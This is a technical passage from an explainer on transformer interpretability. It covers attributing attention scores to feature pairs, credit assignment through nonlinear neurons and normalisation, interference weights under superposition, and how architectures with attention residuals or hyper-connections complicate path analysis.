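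As with the Aunt Sally prompt, the frozen attention patterns don't show why a head attended where it did. "National" has little influence in the acronym graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects attention. The omission is more serious in a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended, where option B is 1945. The graph correctly traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but it leaves out the step in which the model selected 1945.

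### Attention scores as pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues added this step to the graphs, using the feature pairs described above for the Aunt Sally prompt. With $x_i = \sum_s a_s f_s$ and $x_j = \sum_t b_t g_t$, each plus an error, the attention score is

$$x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j = \sum_{s,t} a_s b_t\; f_s^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, g_t \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}.$$

Researchers can then list the pairs that contributed most. They also need to know which heads carried each link. The number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by finding features in the stream at every layer, so that no link crosses more than one layer of heads.

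In the multiple-choice question, the important heads attended to option B because features there marked it as a correct answer. When the researchers weakened those features in the keys at B and strengthened them at another option, the model's answer changed. Error nodes still hid much of how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

A graph with frozen attention patterns can omit a step that determines the model's answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the graph has strong links from "banana", and the features at that position don't explain the difference. Different heads carry the links in the two cases. One group attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another does so when they don't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries changed the answer from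 "Yes" to "No". The answer therefore depends on which heads attend to "banana", and a graph with frozen patterns doesn't explain why they do.

The method explains attention scores before softmax converts them into attention weights. Each weight depends on the scores at all positions, so a head may attend to one position mainly because something lowered the scores of the others. Kamath and colleagues can calculate these negative contributions but have to look for the important ones by hand.

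Two methods from 2026 address the same problem without attribution graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* looks for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend from one token to another. This method needs only one run of the model, without patching or a second network. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space where queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts, including some that represent categories of meaning and some that represent which items belong together.

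### Tracing by source position in 2026

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, study how a rule or a piece of evidence in a prompt affects the answer. They take the usual sum for the output of a layer's heads and keep only the terms from the positions $S$ that the rule or evidence occupies:

$$B_i = \sum_{\text{heads}}\; \sum_{j \in S} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

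The mixing objection applies to this quantity on its own, since the hidden states in $S$ can contain information from earlier text. Chen and colleagues therefore compare it with its value on a second prompt that changes only the content of the rule or evidence, keeping the answer so far the same. Any difference $\Delta B_i$ must originate in the changed text, as in activation patching. Multiplying $\Delta B_i$ by the gradient of the next token's log-probability gives an estimate of its effect. This estimate excludes information that first passed through positions outside $S$, which goes into a remainder term.

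The estimate shows that information can reach a position without deciding the answer, either because its contributions are too small or because contributions from different layers and positions cancel. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues took the difference between the hidden states on the two prompts and added it to the run on the changed prompt. This restored the original behaviour in 98 percent of cases for rules and 81 percent for evidence, averaged over three models. Differences taken from text without a rule or evidence restored it in 8 and 34 percent of cases, respectively.

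Solinsky and Pakhomov followed grammatical number from a noun to a later verb, using prompts such as "the men in the park". When they removed plural features from the hidden states at the noun, Pythia-70M switched to singular verbs, and when they added those features to a singular noun, it switched to plural verbs. Singular features had less effect, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default. They found similar results in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. Some of the features that Pythia-70M put on plural nouns did not affect the verb, so finding a feature at a position was not enough to show that the model used it for agreement.

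## Where does the separation into paths and subspaces break down?

The path expansion of Elhage and colleagues keeps the terms in a hidden state separate only when attention patterns are held fixed and the model has no MLPs or normalisation. In full-size language models, MLPs combine terms, normalisation makes the reading of each term depend on all the others, and the residual stream probably stores more kinds of information than it has dimensions. Some models released in 2026 also do not use a single running sum.

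### A neuron that needs two tokens

In the red-car example, the state at the position of "car" is (0,1,1,0). The second number marks "car" as the own token, and the third marks "red" as the previous one. Suppose an MLP neuron adds these two numbers, subtracts 1, and outputs the result if it is positive:

$$n = \max(0,\ x_2 + x_3 - 1).$$

| Information present | $x_2 + x_3 - 1$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
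| "red" and "car" | 1 | 1 |
| "car" only | 0 | 0 |
| "red" only | 0 | 0 |
| neither | −1 | 0 |

The neuron computes a logical AND of "red" and "car". Removing either token eliminates the whole output, so by that measure the two tokens account for 200 percent of it. Starting with neither token and adding just one leaves the output at zero, so by that measure neither accounts for any of it. If a component simply added up its inputs, the two measures would agree and the shares would total 100 percent. This neuron writes to the stream only when both tokens are present, so its output is attributable to the pair rather than to either token alone.

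We can still divide the credit, but only by adopting a rule, because the model doesn't determine which split is right. The Shapley rule averages over the orders in which the tokens could be added, and gives each token half. Another rule, integrated gradients, raises both inputs gradually from zero and credits each with its part of the rise in output. Here it also gives each token half. The rules disagree if we change the neuron to $\max(0,\ 0.6x_2 + 0.9x_3 - 1)$, which still activates only when both words are present, with an output of 0.5. The Shapley rule again splits the credit equally, while integrated gradients gives 60 percent to "red" and 40 percent to "car".

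Circuit researchers often freeze attention patterns, and we could treat the neuron the same way by recording that it was on and holding that fixed. The first version of the neuron then becomes linear, with each token contributing 1 and the constant contributing −1. But this leaves out that the neuron would have been off if either word had been missing.

Elhage and colleagues accept that they can't expand paths through an MLP. They suggest treating each neuron as a unit of its own. In a one-layer model, the neurons' inputs before the nonlinearity still split exactly by token:

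$$W_I W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes \big(W_I W_O^h W_V^h W_E\big).$$

$W_E$ holds the token embeddings and $W_I$ holds the MLP's input weights. The first term gives each token's contribution to each neuron's input at the token's own position, and the other terms give its contribution when head $h$ attends to it. If we ignore normalisation, the last MLP's output also affects the next-token scores linearly. A researcher can therefore trace which tokens jointly activate a neuron and which predictions that neuron changes.

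Single neurons are often hard to interpret, so recent work mostly uses features that a second network learns from the MLP, as in attribution graphs. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes a feature that is strongly active only on line breaks. Its fifty strongest activations all fall within repeated declarations in program code. Tokens such as "public" and ");" raise the feature's input through attention about equally at line breaks and at other whitespace. But the other whitespace tokens also lower that input directly, so the contribution from attention is normally enough to activate the feature only at a line break. The feature behaves much like an AND of "among declarations" and "at a line break", and it raises the scores of whitespace as the next token.

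This answer works well for anyone following information through a model, because a head that copies such a feature moves something we can label, but it doesn't help someone who wants a percentage for every input word.

### Division by the size of the whole vector

Most models normalise the stream each time a component reads it. The standard formula is

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta,$$

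where $\mu$ is the mean of the vector's entries, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Researchers can fold everything except the division by $\sigma$ into the neighbouring weights. If $x$ is a sum of contents $x^{(s)}$, a component with input matrix $W$ then reads

$$\frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\sum_s W x^{(s)}$$

plus a constant. Every content in the vector affects $\sigma(x)$, and so affects how strongly the component reads all the others. A long vector from another component can therefore swamp "red" in the red-car example, just as later additions can swamp a token's embedding, even if nothing touches the dimensions that hold "red".

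Still, the division scales everything in the vector by the same factor, so it can't mix information stored in separate subspaces or change the proportions within one reading. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat it as a variable reweighting of the paths. They concede that this makes paths through different layers hard to compare, since each layer divides by a different number.

Another problem arises when a researcher wants to know what would happen without one of the terms. A common shortcut, direct logit attribution, calculates what a head adds to the next-token scores while holding $\sigma$ at its recorded value, but removing the head's output also changes $\sigma$. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found that on GPT-2 Small the shortcut's result differed from the true effect of removing a head's output by, on average, 49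 percent of the size of that effect.

Baroni and colleagues then removed the division altogether in all four sizes of GPT-2, extending Heimersheim (2024), *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, which had done this for GPT-2 Small. They replaced $\sigma$ with a fixed average, one normalisation step at a time, and trained the model a little after each replacement, because replacing them all at once ruins the model. On a filtered collection of text, the loss was 0.03 to 0.10 nats higher than that of the best comparison model with normalisation. In the new version of GPT-2 Small, the error of direct logit attribution is exactly zero, as the algebra requires.

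GPT-2 can therefore predict text almost as well without the division, which is encouraging for the residual stream view. But removing the division makes the models overconfident. The largest one also fails so badly on a few unusual texts that its average loss on the unfiltered collection is 130, although its median loss is 1.09, close to the original's 1.01.

A few "confidence neurons" in the last MLP may be part of the reason. They shift all the next-token scores by about the same amount, which softmax cancels out, but their output is large enough to change $\sigma$. When Baroni and colleagues fixed three of these neurons at their average values, the loss of GPT-2 Medium rose, but the loss of the version without normalisation did not change. These neurons affect the prediction almost entirely by rescaling the contributions of everything else, which no single path in the expansion would show.

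Removing normalisation didn't make attribution patching, a fast gradient estimate of activation patching, more accurate on 480 prompts from the Mary-and-John task, so other nonlinearities probably cause most of its error.

### More features than dimensions

A stream with 768 dimensions can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the dimensions by about 100 to 1, and all of them write to the same stream. Models seem to use superposition, which means they store more features than the stream has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

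Suppose three features share a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. A component that reads the first feature also picks up −0.5 times each of the others. A neuron with a threshold can filter out small errors like this, at least while few features are active at once, but a head's value matrix has no threshold, so it passes them on.

In the red-car example, we could tell from the weights alone which word the second head moved, because the virtual weights from the first head were either zero or the identity. When directions overlap, hardly any virtual weight is zero, and a large one may connect two unrelated things. Turner and colleagues call such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

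To find some, they trained a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional stream, four heads, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and no normalisation. They replaced its MLP with 4,096 learned features and multiplied out the connections among tokens, positions, features and next-token scores. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights, which they judged by two measures. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how far the model's predictions would move without it:

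$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

where $a$ lists the weight's contributions to the next-token scores, $p$ is the model's probability for each token, and the average runs over the training text. Its helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one removes it. A harmful weight has a negative score, because the model predicts better without it.

Turner and colleagues' main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model correctly predicts that "E" follows "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to the next-token scores raises the score of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight can only make predictions worse, but it does little damage because other paths usually outweigh it. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When they ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead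 of size, "T" came first and "E" second, both sensible continuations.

For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights pointed to pieces of Chinese characters and were helpful. But across the whole model, helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Effectiveness separated them better. In each family of weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Removing the least effective 70 percent of weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07.

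With data on how the model behaves, a reader of weights can therefore discard most of the interference, but a very large number of weights remains. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent were helpful on average, which would mean over 150 million helpful weights in a one-layer model. However, Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4 percent of the weights provide 90 percent of the total benefit, and they suspect that a better choice of units would give a sparser picture.

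The model is tiny, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so the amount of interference may not be typical. But the "utions" example is strong evidence that interference exists, because tokens and next-token scores need no interpretation. It is also another reason to be cautious about composition scores such as Wang's, since two heads can score above chance without their connection helping the model.

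### Designs without a single running sum

As layers add to the stream, its length grows, and normalisation makes each new vector count for less, so later layers have to write larger vectors to have any influence. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) gives this as one reason for replacing the running sum. It also objects that a layer receives a single state that "conflates all earlier layer outputs", which is much like the mixing objection applied to layers instead of positions.

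In their design, each layer chooses its own mixture of the earlier outputs at the same position:

$$h_l = \sum_{i} \alpha_{i\to l}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{i\to l} = \mathrm{softmax}_i\big(w_l\cdot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big).$$

Here $v_0$ is the token embedding, $v_i$ is the output of the $i$-th attention or MLP layer, and $w_l$ is a learned vector. RMSNorm brings the outputs to a common size before the comparison. A version that uses fewer resources sums the outputs within each block of layers, then selects among these block sums, the embedding and the current block's sum so far.

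A model with ordinary residual connections needed 1.25 times as much computation to reach the same loss as the block version. At 48 billion parameters, the block version matched or beat the ordinary one on all 15 benchmarks. These results suggest that the running sum hurts performance, though some of the gain may come from smoother training rather than better access to early information. In a 16-layer model, the embedding kept a noticeable weight at every depth, especially in the inputs to attention, so later layers in this design apparently still draw directly on each position's own token. However, the weights don't measure each output's share of the total, because the output vectors they multiply differ in length.

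Hyper-connections, which keep several parallel streams at each position, change the sum in another way. If the rows of $X_l$ are the streams, the update is

$$X_{l+1} = M_l X_l + w_l\, f_l(r_l X_l).$$

The row $r_l$ sets how much the layer reads from each stream, the column $w_l$ sets how much it writes to each, and the matrix $M_l$ mixes the streams. *mHC*, by Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025), introduced a version in which $M_l$ has no negative entries and each of its rows and columns sums to 1. This keeps the mixing from amplifying the signal as it passes through many layers.

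In both designs, the input to a layer is still a sum with one term for each earlier component:

$$\text{input}_l = \sum_k c_{k\to l}\; o_k .$$

The factor $c_{k\to l}$ is always 1 in an ordinary transformer. It is $\alpha_{k\to l}$ with attention residuals and $r_l M_{l-1}\cdots M_{k+1} w_k$, which is also a single number, with hyper-connections. Virtual weights therefore need to include this extra factor. Since the factors can vary with the token, a path expansion has to take them from an actual run and hold them fixed, as it already does with attention patterns.

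The claim that information persists at constant strength no longer holds. With attention residuals, a layer can give an output almost no weight, and a later layer can still use it. Changing the weights can also undo the red-car collision, in which "red car" and "car red" both left (1,1). If a later layer gives the head's output a weight of 0.9 and the embedding 0.1, it receives (0.9, 0.1) for "red car" and (0.1, 0.9) for "car red". Parallel streams could also separate the two by keeping the embedding mainly in one stream and the head's output mainly in another.

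Activation patching also has to change. In an ordinary model, replacing the hidden state at one layer and position replaces everything that later layers can read at that position from the layers below. With the full version of attention residuals, the mixture $h_l$ goes only to layer $l$, so later layers can still read the original outputs of the layers below after $h_l$ is replaced. To get the same effect as in an ordinary model, a researcher would have to replace all the stored outputs at that position, or all the streams in a model with hyper-connections.

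Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention Residuals*, go further and cut the vector into slices, with a separate selection of layers for each slice. This should help if different subspaces hold information from different layers. With eight slices, the loss of a 350-million-parameter model fell from 2.876 to 2.848, but models with 100 million and 1 billion parameters hardly improved, and sixteen slices did worse than one at all three sizes. The Kimi Team had also tried sixteen and found no benefit. Slicing would also make individual coordinates matter, because a rotation that moved content between slices would change what the model computes.

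Several large models with open weights now use one of these designs. Kimi (2026), in *Kimi K3*, announced a 2.8-trillion-parameter model built on attention residuals. Its weights were released on July 27, 2026, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. The Kimi Team ran its tests on the Kimi Linear architecture, but the released version of Kimi Linear still has ordinary residual connections, according to Raschka's guide to attention residuals. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model with the block version of attention residuals. DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4*, released two models with constrained hyper-connections, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters. Tencent's Hy4-preview and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next have related designs with four streams or branches, according to Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*.

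Zhao and colleagues examined the smaller DeepSeek model, which has 43 layers and four streams. A typical attention or MLP layer did most of its reading and writing in about two streams, though which two changed with depth. The streams mixed mainly in the first half of the model. Switching off the mixing in layers 22 to 42 raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by only 1.9 percent, while switching it off in the earlier layers raised perplexity by 41 percent. Fixing each early mixing matrix at its average over many tokens raised perplexity by 0.2 percent. For this model, one could therefore treat the early mixing as constant and ignore the late mixing without losing much, but one would still have to run the model to get the reading and writing weights.

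The DeepSeek models make heatmaps harder to interpret in another way, because their attention layers compress the keys and values of neighbouring positions into shared entries. A weight on a compressed entry covers several positions, so it doesn't even identify a single position.
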